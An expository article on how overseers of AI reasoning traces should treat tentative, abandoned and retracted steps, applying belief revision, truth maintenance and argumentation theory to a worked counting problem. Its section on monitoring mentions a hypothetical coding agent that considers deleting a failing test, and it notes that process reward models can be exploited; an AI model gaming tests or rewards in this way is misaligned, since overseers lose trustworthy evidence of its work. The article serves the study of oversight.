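# How oversight should judge abandoned and retracted steps in AI reasoning

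## Tentative, abandoned and retracted steps in AI reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. It can run to thousands of words and includes guesses, checks, false starts, and claims that the model later retracts, so much of it is not part of any argument for the final answer.

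Anyone who judges a reasoning trace has to decide how much weight to give withdrawn steps. In an ordinary trace, these steps stay in the model's context, the text it draws on to produce each next word, so later steps can still use them. A few experimental systems delete withdrawn text. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model can issue a backtrack command, and the surrounding software then replaces the failed branch in the context with a short note on why it failed.

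An overseer is a person or program that reads a trace in order to reward, select, check or flag it. A step is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence or short passage that makes one move. Researchers divide traces into steps in different ways. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) treats each passage between blank lines as a step. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, treat each line as a step, which gives a median of 330 to 405 steps per trace on competition mathematics. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, thought human annotators could not handle so many steps, so they grouped them into larger sections, averaging 16 per trace. The choice affects the verdict because a mistake and its repair can fall inside one section, which gets a single label of right or wrong.

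Some providers release only a summary of the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction. An overseer who sees only the summary may never learn that the model retracted a step.

### Why models explore and backtrack

Training partly explains why models abandon and retract steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward depended on a correct final answer and a required format, and the developers did not constrain the reasoning before the answer. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard problems from an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer,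 it re-examined earlier steps and tried alternative approaches more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this sort of training shapes the trace only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. A dead end therefore has little effect on the reward as long as the model recovers from it.

Reinforcement learning may strengthen this habit without creating it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a finding that models already showed self-reflection at epoch 0, before the training had changed them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the finished DeepSeek-R1 also learned from filtered traces, some of which human annotators had corrected, so its human-looking patterns may come partly from the choice of data.

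Backtracking can help when it is uncertain which of several approaches is correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Markovian* that when a task holds no uncertainty, an optimal policy never needs to backtrack, since a wrong step plus its repair takes longer than the right step. Their example of an uncertain task has four equally likely candidate answers. A policy that cannot react to feedback commits to one and succeeds a quarter of the time, while a policy that rules out each candidate that fails always finds the answer eventually. However, the adaptive policy receives a reward signal at each candidate. A model in the middle of a trace receives none and has to check its own work, so the benefit of backtracking depends on how good the checks are.

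Backtracking is normal in successful reasoning traces. Rezazadeh and Davoodi collected 6,000 traces by the open model Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems and used the same model to score every line for backtracking. At a moderate threshold, 93% to 96% of the correct traces contained at least one backtrack, and so did nearly all of the wrong ones. An overseer can therefore infer very little from the mere presence of backtracking. In the wrong traces, unlike the correct ones, backtracks kept occurring late and in clusters. He and colleagues found that about 67.8% of reflections in models of early 2025 were useless, but they selected traces that were likely to contain errors, which probably raised the figure.

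### What overseers use traces for

Overseers put traces to four uses, and a misjudged step does different damage in each.

In training, the overseer's verdict becomes a reward. *VeriGate* (2026) sets out the two common forms. An outcome reward is one number for the whole trace, and usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process reward scores the separate steps, typically by means of a process reward model trained for the purpose, which gives finer feedback but can be biased or open to exploitation. DeepSeek-AI left learned reward models out of its reasoning training for the latter reason. Its method samples 16 traces per question and credits each one with

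(reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 reach the right answer and all 16 have the right format, each of those 4 gets a credit of about +1.7 and each of the other 12 gets about −0.6. That credit applies to every step in a trace, including steps the model withdrew.

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts to pick the best of several answers a model gives to the same question. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that this raised scores by 18.5 percentage points on AIME problems and 9.5 on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. The same verifier can pick an agent's next action. On TauBench, which tests customer-service agents, the success rate rose from 48.7% with one candidate action to 55.7% with nine. Only the ranking matters when choosing among candidates, so a verifier that penalizes withdrawn steps too heavily does harm only if it ranks a worse candidate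 first.

A user checking an answer has one trace, one answer and no answer key, and must determine whether the reasoning is sound. To test such checkers, He et al. built a set of 1,236 traces in which human annotators marked whether each section changed strategy, whether it was useful, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained a correct reflection. Because usefulness and correctness have separate labels, a section can be marked as wrong but still useful in reaching the answer.

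An overseer monitoring an AI's conduct looks for misbehaviour as well as mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things monitoring can detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its trace, or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the trace as potentially far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone, although Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In this kind of monitoring, the withdrawn steps are plans. For example, a coding agent might write that it could delete the failing test, and in the next line that the user wanted the code fixed. The monitor must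 then decide whether the first line warrants an alert.

### Telling the kinds of step apart

Studies of traces often put several of these moves under one label. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, counts as backtracking any point where the model abandons or corrects an earlier idea, calculation or approach and adopts a new one. Such a broad label is convenient for counting these moves but too coarse for judging them, so the table separates six notions. Its examples come from the problem of finding how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3.

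| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition | A claim taken up for the sake of argument, without asserting it | "Suppose no number is a multiple of both 2 and 3." |
| Tentative claim | A claim put forward with a warning that it may be wrong | "I think there are 34 multiples of 3, but I should check." |
| Abandonment | Leaving a line of reasoning without saying that it was wrong | "I could list them: 2, 3, 4, 6… Alternatively, count the multiples." |
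| Retraction | Withdrawing a claim made earlier in the trace, in so many words | "No, 34 can't be right." |
| Correction | A retraction that also puts a right claim in place of the wrong one | "Not 34. There are 33." |
| Live error | A wrong claim on which the final answer or action still rests, whether or not the model has withdrawn it | "84 − 16 = 68", where the 84 includes the wrong 34 |

A supposition differs from a tentative claim in that it can't be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* grades such commitments for human speakers. Someone who asserts something is liable to be wrong about it and must be ready to say how they know it. Someone who conjectures it is just as liable to be wrong but needs only some reason for it, and someone who guesses doesn't need even that. A supposition carries no such liability, so nobody would mark the supposition that starts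 a proof by contradiction as an error, even though it turns out to be false.

The line between abandonment and retraction is less clear in real traces. Marjanović and colleagues show DeepSeek-R1 working on a problem about seating eight people at a round table. In its eighteenth cycle of reconsideration, the model proposes a formula and drops it with "Wait, perhaps not". The researchers label this an abandonment, though the words come close to a retraction. The same trace shows that a model can also move away from a correct answer, as it reaches 720, the right answer, early on and then considers 240 and 480.

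A retraction can also be vague about which step it withdraws. In a trace that Rezazadeh and Davoodi annotated, the model reaches a contradiction, writes that the error may be in its "initial steps", and then attributes it to one algebraic expansion. Its final answer is 134, but the correct answer is 110.

Philosophers of language have studied retraction between people. *Actually Scratch That* distinguishes retraction from amendment, a distinction close to the one above between retraction and correction. In *Nevermind* (2024), Bussière-Caraes and colleagues treat a retraction as a proposal to return the conversation to an earlier state. It cannot erase the fact that the original remark was made, and it can fail. In their example, Shannon bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain, glances at the forecast and tries to take the bet back, but Raymond replies that it is too late. A reasoning trace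 has no second person to refuse a retraction, but the retraction can also fail if later steps continue from the old claim.

To find a live error, the overseer has to follow the dependent steps (steps whose support includes an earlier step) from the wrong claim to the answer, because wording does not determine whether an error is live.

### One question, three traces

The counting problem has a short solution. Add the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3, then subtract the 16 multiples of 6, which the sum counts twice. The answer is 67. Now take three traces that begin in the same way:

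- s1: There are 50 multiples of 2.
- s2: There are 34 multiples of 3. (This is wrong.)
- s3: Together that makes 84.
- s4: Wait, 3 × 34 is 102, so there are 33.

After that they part:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5 | Together that makes 83. | There are 16 multiples of 6. | There are 17 multiples of 6. (This is wrong.) |
| s6 | There are 16 multiples of 6. | 84 − 16 = 68. | 84 − 17 = 67. |
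| s7 | 83 − 16 = 67. | | |

All three traces contain the same retraction at s4, word for word, and its correction to 33 is right. But s3 depends on s2, and s4 does not mention s3. Only trace A carries the correction through, by redoing the sum at s5. Its two wrong claims, 34 and 84, remain in the trace, but the answer does not depend on them.

In trace B, the model retracts the 34 but then uses the 84 it derived from the 34. Both numbers are wrong and still affect the answer, which is one too high.

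Trace C has the same fault and also counts 17 multiples of 6 up to 100, when there are 16. The total and the number subtracted from it are each one too high, so the two errors cancel and the model arrives at 67 from three wrong numbers.

Trace C is contrived, but models do sometimes reach right answers through invalid derivations. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic arithmetic word problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used quantities other than those the problem called for. The rate for large models on ordinary mathematics could be quite different. These models had only 124 million parameters, the hardest problems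 were longer than any in their training, and all the arithmetic was modulo 23, which makes an invalid derivation more likely than usual to produce the right number.

### Two ways to misjudge a trace

An overseer who marks trace A down for s2 and s3 raises a false alarm, because those steps are harmless and were withdrawn. The opposite mistake is a missed error, passing a trace that contains a live error. This can happen in at least two ways. An overseer without the answer key might pass trace B because s4 looks like an honest repair. An overseer with the key would reject B but pass C, and a pure outcome reward would give C the same credit as A.

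Correcting for leniency can make a grader too strict. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade security analyses, given the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Of 34 incorrect analyses, the jury labelled only 4 as incorrect, and it often chose the verdict "partially correct". Under a stricter rubric, which required quoted code as evidence for each condition of a vulnerability, it labelled almost no analysis correct. The jury graded whole analyses rather than withdrawn steps, so these figures do not apply to retractions, but an overseer of retractions must also choose how strict to be.

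There are three views on when a wrong step should count against a trace. The strictest is that every wrong step counts, even if the model later withdraws it. The most lenient is that only the final answer counts, or the model's final argument for it. The middle view is that a wrong step counts only while something else in the trace still depends on it.

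## Belief revision: what must go when a claim is withdrawn

Claims in a reasoning trace build on one another, so withdrawing one can leave others without support. The theory of belief revision addresses the general problem of which other beliefs someone must drop, and which they can keep, when they give one up.

The study of belief revision took shape in the 1980s, when computer scientists were looking for sound ways to update databases and philosophers were asking what makes a change of belief rational. Its standard model, AGM, is named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

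### Belief sets and how they change

The AGM model represents what someone believes by a set of sentences, K. The set is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it equals Cn(K), the set of everything that follows from K. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took K to contain what a person is committed to believing, which is more than they believe. Levi's reading suits a reasoning trace, because an overseer can work out what the written claims imply without deciding whether a language model has beliefs.

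There are three ways to change K:

- Expansion, K+p, adds a claim p and everything that then follows: K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Nothing leaves the set.
- Contraction, K÷p, removes p and puts nothing in its place.
- Revision, K*p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

Withdrawing a claim is different from asserting its negation. In an example from Fermé and Hansson's *Criticism of the Model* (2018), someone believes their latchkey is on them (p), but feels in the usual pocket and doesn't find it. They stop believing p, but they don't yet believe the opposite. This is a contraction by p. Concluding that the key isn't on them would be a revision by ¬p ("not p").

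In a reasoning trace, a model often withdraws a claim and denies it in the same remark. "No, 34 can't be right" does both, while "I'm no longer sure of the 34" only withdraws the claim. If the model then counts again and arrives at 34, it contradicts the first remark but not the second.

The AGM model builds a correction out of a contraction and an expansion, by a formula known as the Levi identity:

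K*p = (K÷¬p)+p

Adding a claim p safely takes two steps: removing its negation, ¬p (contraction), and then adding p (expansion). In the counting problem, suppose p is "there are 33 multiples of 3". The claim that there are 34 implies ¬p, because a count has only one value, so the contraction must remove that claim along with ¬p. The expansion then adds the claim that there are 33. Only the contraction is difficult, since adding a claim involves no choice about what to give up.

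The reverse construction, the Harper identity, defines contraction in terms of revision: K÷p = K ∩ (K*¬p). In words, someone who withdraws p keeps the beliefs they would still hold if they came to think p false.

### Six conditions on a contraction

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson did not prescribe one way to contract a belief set. They laid down conditions, or postulates, that any reasonable way should meet. The six basic ones are these:

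| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result is again closed under logical consequence. | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) |
| Success | The result does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth. | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K÷p |
| Inclusion | Contraction adds nothing. | K÷p ⊆ K |
| Vacuity | If p was not in K, nothing changes. | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent claims get the same treatment. | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q |
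| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything that was in K. | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p |

Vacuity applies when a model writes "scrap that" about something the trace never claimed or implied. Success requires not only crossing out p but also making sure the remaining sentences do not imply it, because the result is closed.

### What the 34 takes with it

After s3, the trace on the counting problem contains or relies on four claims:

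- There are 50 multiples of 2.
- There are 34 multiples of 3.
- The total is the first count plus the second. (This is the addition rule.)
- The total is 84.

If an overseer crosses out only the 34, the other three claims still imply it, because 84 − 50 = 34. To get rid of the 34, the overseer must also give up the 50, the addition rule or the 84. In trace B the model keeps all three, so its claims still imply that there are 34 multiples of 3, which contradicts its claim that there are 33.

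Giving up any one of the three would be enough, and logic does not determine which. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, makes the same point with a database that contains four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four must be removed, but their logical form does not show which one.

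The AGM construction, called partial meet contraction, makes this choice explicit. It starts from the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that don't imply the withdrawn claim. If we treat the four claims above as the whole set, and addition and subtraction as part of the logic, there are three remainders:

- the 50 and the addition rule
- the 50 and the 84
- the addition rule and the 84

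A selection function then picks the best remainder or remainders, and the contraction keeps only what the chosen ones have in common. Choosing only the first discards the 84. Choosing the first two, because neither seems better, leaves only the 50, and choosing all three leaves nothing.

On closed belief sets, both extreme policies work badly. Gärdenfors reports that if someone revises K by a claim that contradicts it and always keeps only what all the remainders share, they end up with just the new claim and its consequences. He also reports that if they always pick a single remainder, they end up with an opinion on every sentence in the language, including those they had no opinion on before. Partial meet contraction allows everything in between. An operation on a belief set satisfies all six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction.

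Something outside logic has to guide the selection. Gärdenfors proposed epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry. People should give up the least entrenched beliefs first, so they would usually give up a report of a single fact before a law of nature. The addition rule would therefore stay. An overseer would probably also keep the 50, which is easy to check, and drop the 84. But the obvious reason for dropping the 84 is that the model got it by adding 34 to 50, and a closed belief set doesn't record where its members came from.

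The choice is harder when the model withdraws a conclusion. If the model had noticed only that 84 was too high, the error could have been in either count or in the addition, and it would have had to check all three. The model in the trace that Rezazadeh and Davoodi annotated faced the same problem when it reached its contradiction.

### The dispute over Recovery

Recovery is the most debated of the six postulates. It is meant to stop a contraction from removing too much. The latchkey example fits it well, because when the key turns up half a second later, the owner's beliefs go back to what they were.

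Recovery does not fit other cases, such as this one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells them that the book is a novel, so they give up the belief that she had a child, and with it the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. Later they learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery then requires them to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although their only evidence for either was the novel.

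The belief that Cleopatra had a son returns because the contraction kept the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son." This conditional follows from the original belief that she had a son, but it does not by itself imply that she had a child, so the contraction did not have to remove it. Fermé and Hansson give an arithmetical example of the same effect. Someone believes that a number x is divisible by 2 and by 6. They withdraw the first claim, so they must also withdraw the second. They then learn that x is divisible by 8, which implies that it is divisible by 2. Recovery restores the belief that x is divisible by 6, and together with divisibility by 8, this commits them to x being divisible by 24.

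This could matter in a trace. Suppose the model begins to doubt that there are at least 30 multiples of 3, and so gives up its count of 34 as well. It then works out that 3 × 31 is 93, so there are more than 30. An overseer who followed Recovery would have to treat the count of 34 as restored, even though the model has shown only that there are more than 30.

David Makinson, who helped formulate the Recovery postulate, defended it by arguing that the counterexamples assume someone believes one thing only because of another. He argued that a belief set contains no such information, and that Recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory without it. Sven Ove Hansson replied that actual human beliefs always come with some structure of justification. He added that if naked theories provide no counterexamples to Recovery, they also seem to provide no examples that confirm it.

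The other reply, by Glaister in *Recovery recovered* (2001), is that people who say they are giving up one belief usually mean to give up more, and the context shows how much more. In the Cleopatra case, Glaister would have the reader give up three claims at once: that she had a son or a daughter, that she had a son or no daughter, and that she had a daughter or no son. The second is logically equivalent to the conditional that caused the trouble, so giving it up keeps the belief that she had a son from returning. Makinson, reviewing the article, thought the two replies might have common ground, since context may indicate that someone is dropping a belief together with all beliefs that depend on it.

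For reasoning traces, Hansson has the stronger argument. A trace usually gives at least some indication of how the model reached its claims, so it is not a naked theory. Makinson's suggested common ground is also the natural reading of "Wait, 3 × 34 is 102", in which the model gives up the 34 and whatever it derived from that number. Pollock and Gillies argue more generally, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, that an account of belief change cannot work from beliefs and their logical relations alone, but must also use the arguments that support the beliefs.

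Recovery has proved difficult to avoid when belief sets are closed. A milder-sounding condition, that contraction by p may remove a belief only if that belief helped to imply p, brings Recovery back. An operation called severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but it can force someone to give up unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one of these beliefs cannot be given up without the other.

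The dispute over Recovery largely doesn't affect corrections. Gärdenfors shows that revision through the Levi identity satisfies the basic postulates for revision even if the contraction inside it violates Recovery. The dispute matters mainly for traces in which the model withdraws a claim without replacing it and later readmits all or part of it.

### Belief bases

Hansson and others developed the belief base as an alternative to the belief set, and it records some of what a belief set leaves out. It contains only the beliefs that someone holds independently of the rest, and it is not closed under logical consequence. The person also believes what follows from the base, but only because the base implies it. When the base no longer supports a derived belief, the person automatically gives it up.

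The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob infers Smith's vote from the party's position because he believes she will vote as the party does. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it.

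The counting problem works the same way. At s3 the model writes "Together that makes 84", so the 84 is derived, and the base holds only the 50, the 34 and the addition rule. Withdrawing the 34 now leaves a single remainder, which contains the 50 and the rule. This remainder doesn't imply 84, so the 84 is removed too, without anyone having to select it. Once the 33 is added, the base implies 83, the number the model writes at s5 of trace A.

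If the model had found the 84 independently, say by looking up the total in a table, the 84 would also belong in the base. There would again be three remainders, and the overseer would have to choose among them. So whether the 84 must go depends on how the model arrived at it.

Contraction on bases also doesn't satisfy Recovery. In the example with more than 30 multiples of 3, the base loses the 34 and keeps no conditional that could restore it.

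Bases have another advantage for traces, which are often temporarily inconsistent. At s4 the model works out that 3 × 34 is 102 before it gives up the 34, so the trace briefly contains both a claim and its refutation. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent belief sets are identical. Inconsistent bases can still differ from one another, so someone can add the new information first and remove the conflict afterwards.

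### Recording the reasons

Truth maintenance systems, also called reason maintenance systems, are programs that store the support for each claim explicitly. Jon Doyle built an influential one in 1979. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, compares it with the AGM theory and sets out how it works. A separate program, the problem solver, makes the inferences and reports them. The maintenance system then works out which claims currently have support:

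1. Each claim gets a node. Each inference gets a justification, which lists the nodes that must be IN (accepted) and any nodes that must be OUT (not accepted) for the inference to hold.
2. A node is IN if at least one of its justifications holds, and OUT otherwise. A starting claim can have a justification with nothing on either list, which always holds.
3. When a justification fails, the system checks whether the node has another that still holds. If not, the node goes OUT.
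4. The system then rechecks every justification that used the node, and continues until no label changes.

Support must also be well-founded, which means that it must lead back to starting claims without going in a circle.

OUT means only that a claim lacks support. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) warns against confusing lack of belief in a claim with belief in its negation. Contraction by p and revision by ¬p differ in the same way.

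The list of nodes that must be OUT lets an overseer withdraw a claim without deleting anything. The overseer can record that the 34 holds as long as "the 34 is wrong" is OUT. The calculation at s4 then justifies "the 34 is wrong", so the 34 loses its support. This suits an ordinary trace, where the withdrawn text stays on the page.

The procedure runs identically on all three traces up to s4. The 50 and the 34 come IN as starting claims, and the 84 comes IN because both of them are. At s4, "the 34 is wrong" comes IN, so the 34 goes OUT. The only justification for the 84 uses the 34, so the 84 goes OUT as well, even though s4 doesn't mention it. The 33 comes IN. The remaining steps then give these labels:

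| Trace | IN at the end | OUT at the end | Justification for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 33, 83, 16, 67 | 34, 84 | 83 − 16 = 67: both inputs are IN |
| B | 50, 33, 16 | 34, 84, 68 | 84 − 16 = 68: the 84 is OUT |
| C | 50, 33, 17 | 34, 84, 67 | 84 − 17 = 67: the 84 is OUT |

The answers in traces B and C are never IN. The 84 had lost its support before the model used it at s6, so the justification recorded there fails from the start. The answer in trace C, 67, is correct but still unsupported, because the model has undermined every reason it gave for it.

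The wrong 17 in trace C stays IN because the model never withdrew it and the system doesn't check arithmetic. If the model had redone the calculation at s5, as in trace A, but still used 17 multiples of 6, it would have written 83 − 17 = 66. Both inputs and the answer would be IN, and the answer would be wrong. The procedure only finds claims that have lost their support, so an overseer needs some other check for errors that nobody has withdrawn.

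Abandonment changes no labels either, so the claims in an abandoned line of reasoning stay IN and later steps can use them.

### When a conclusion has a second justification

A claim can lose one justification and remain IN if another holds. Suppose the model in trace C added one more step: "Check: 33 of the numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and 100 − 33 = 67." This step is correct and uses neither the 34 nor the 84. The 67 now has two justifications. The first fails but the second holds, so the 67 is IN.

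A check that only runs the original calculation backwards cannot restore a withdrawn claim. If the model writes "67 + 17 = 84, so that works", an overseer might record the 67 and the 17 as a new justification for the 84. The 84 and the 67 would then support each other, but neither would have independent support, so both stay OUT.

De Kleer's system makes it easier to see whether two justifications are independent. It labels each claim with the sets of assumptions that the claim ultimately rests on. In trace C, the 84's label is {50, 34} and the 67's is {50, 34, 17}. When the calculation at s4 rules out the 34, every set that contains it becomes unusable, and the 67 has none left. With the extra check, the 67 has a second set, which contains only the claim that 33 numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and that set remains usable. In trace A, the 67's label is {50, 33, 16}, which never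 included the 34.

Labels of this kind can also separate suppositions from assertions. Anything the model derives after writing "Suppose no number is a multiple of both 2 and 3" carries that supposition in its label, so an overseer can distinguish it from what the model derived without the supposition. Doyle's system works with one consistent set of claims at a time, whereas de Kleer designed his to hold several incompatible sets at once. He had been working on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, which need to compare the consequences of conflicting assumptions.

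De Kleer also showed how such records save work. In a small search problem with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, trying every combination in full took 24 slow calculations. Going back to the latest choice after each contradiction reduced this to 14. Eight of those were still avoidable, some because the program kept changing a choice that had nothing to do with the contradiction. A model that responds to a contradiction by redoing its latest step can waste effort in the same way.

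### Limits of these methods

Logical closure is a severe idealisation, especially when it covers arithmetic. If Cn included all of arithmetic, the correct answer of 67 would be in K as soon as someone stated the question, and adding the wrong answer of 34 would make K inconsistent. All three traces would then have the same belief set after s2, containing every sentence, and the theory could not distinguish them. Fermé and Hansson note in defence of closure that it covers only the inferences someone builds into Cn, which need not go beyond simple propositional logic. Restricting Cn avoids this inconsistency, but the overseer must then decide how much arithmetic to include. In the example above, Cn had to include enough to derive 34 from 84 and 50, but too little to count the multiples of 3.

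Truth maintenance avoids closure by working only with the claims and inferences it receives. Doyle's system would not record that the 84 and the 50 imply the 34 unless the problem solver had reported that inference. These systems were built for problem solvers that report every inference they make, but a reasoning trace includes no such report. "Together that makes 84" leaves out which numbers the model added, and someone has to work that out before any labels can spread.

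Mistakes at this stage cause mistakes in the labels. An overseer who assumed that the model in trace C had carried its correction through might record the 67 as 83 − 16, and the answer would then be labelled IN. Matching steps by the values they contain is also unreliable. In the extra check above, 33 counts the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and it happens to equal the number of multiples of 3. An overseer who linked the two would wrongly record the check as depending on s4.

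According to Doyle, Gärdenfors also objected to storing reasons because people rarely remember why they believe something, and because keeping track of reasons takes too much computation. Doyle replied that an entrenchment ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much computation to keep up to date. The objection about memory is weaker for a trace, since the earlier steps are still there to read. But a record of justifications describes only how the written claims support one another, and only experiments can show whether a withdrawn claim still affects what the model writes next.

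## Defeasible reasoning: conclusions that later steps can defeat

Philosophers and computer scientists who study defeasible reasoning examine how a reasonable claim can stop being reasonable and how it can become reasonable again. These questions come before belief revision, which starts when someone decides to give up a claim.

An inference is defeasible when it gives a good reason for its conclusion but does not guarantee it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Pollock gives the example of a wall that looks grey. Someone who sees the wall can reasonably conclude that it is grey. If they later learn that it is white and only looks grey in the dim light, they should drop the conclusion. They were not at fault for drawing it, because how a wall looks is normally a good guide to its colour.

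Deduction, by contrast, is monotonic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, if some premises entail a conclusion, so does any larger set of premises that includes them. Nobody can consistently give up the conclusion of a valid deduction and keep all its premises. But someone who has concluded from seeing many white swans that all swans are white can drop that generalisation when they see a black swan in Australia, and still believe that every swan they saw earlier was white.

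The same thing happens in traces. Suppose a coding agent reads in a library's documentation that a function returns its results in order, and writes "So the list is already sorted." It then runs the function and finds the list out of order. The sentence was false, but the agent had a good reason to write it.

In this example, the agent learned something new. Pollock calls reasoning synchronically defeasible when new information can overturn its conclusion, and diachronically defeasible when further reasoning from the same information can overturn it. A model working on the counting problem receives no new information after the question, so all its retractions are of the diachronic kind.

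### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is anything that should make a reasoner drop a defeasible conclusion. Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion in this case, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the generalisation that they all are. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's statement, which means that he might still be right about swans, but his word is no longer a reason to think so.

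In the counting problem, s4 is a rebutter. "Wait, 3 × 34 is 102, so there are 33" shows that the claim at s2 is false, because the 34th multiple of 3 is greater than 100. The model might instead have written an undercutter, such as "Wait, I remembered the 34 from a problem about a different range." This remark would not show that 34 is wrong, but it would remove the model's reason for the number, so the model would need to count again.

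A rebutter also counts against every defeasible inference to the same conclusion, while an undercutter counts against only one inference. If the model had both remembered the 34 and estimated it by dividing 100 by 3 and rounding up, the remark about a different range would defeat only the inference from memory, while the calculation at s4 would defeat both.

*Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) takes up a challenge from Scott Sturgeon, who argues that undercutters work only in combination with beliefs about what the conclusion is based on. Suppose the model had written only "That table covers a different range." This remark would undercut the 34 if the 34 came from the table, but s2 gives no source, so a reader couldn't tell whether it did.

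Two conclusions can also rebut each other. If Jones says it is raining and Smith says it isn't, and both are equally reliable, Pollock advises believing neither until there is more evidence. If Jones is much more reliable, we should believe him. Pollock tried several times to find a general rule for weighing reasons of different strength and considered the problem difficult. In the counting problem the weighing is easy, because s4 gives a calculation and s2 gives no working.

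### Argument graphs and reinstatement

Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony, which was the only evidence against the claim that all swans are white, so the claim is reasonable again, an effect called reinstatement.

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a general theory of it that uses only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Its main definitions are these:

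- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument if, for each of that argument's attackers, some member of S attacks the attacker.
- F(S) is the set of all the arguments that S defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses the grounded extension in work on language models. With finitely many arguments, we can find this extension by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the result stops changing. The first application adds the arguments that nothing attacks, the second adds those they defend, and so on.

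Take a trace in which the model gets a step right, wrongly retracts it, and then withdraws the retraction:

- Count: "3 × 33 is 99 and the next multiple is past 100, so there are 33 multiples of 3."
- Objection: "Wait, 0 is a multiple of 3 too, so 33 is one too few."
- Reply: "No, the numbers start at 1, so 0 isn't one of them."

Reply attacks Objection, and Objection attacks Count. The calculation takes three rounds:

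F(∅) = {Reply}

F({Reply}) = {Reply, Count}

F({Reply, Count}) = {Reply, Count}

Nothing attacks Reply, so even the empty set defends it. Reply then defends Count by attacking Objection, Count's only attacker. Objection stays out because no argument attacks Reply. The third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension contains Reply and Count. The 33 is reinstated even though the model never repeated it. An overseer who crossed out the 33 at "Wait" and left it crossed out would raise a false alarm when the model later used it.

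If the model had stopped after Objection, the grounded extension would have contained only Objection, even though Objection is wrong. The method uses only the arguments someone has made and doesn't check whether they are true, so a correct step can be defeated by a bad objection that nobody answers.

Whoever draws the graph could also add an arrow from Count back to Objection, because a count of 33 contradicts a count of 34. The two would then attack each other, and the grounded extension would be empty until Reply appears. Dung's example of such a standoff is Richard Nixon, who as a Quaker should be a pacifist and as a Republican should not. Once Reply is added, the grounded extension includes Count whether or not Count attacks Objection.

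Dung also defines a more permissive standard, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible conflict-free set that defends all its members. The Nixon case has two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion. By this standard, an overseer could accept either of two conflicting counts. Under the stricter grounded extension, the overseer would accept neither count until the model gives a reason to reject one of them.

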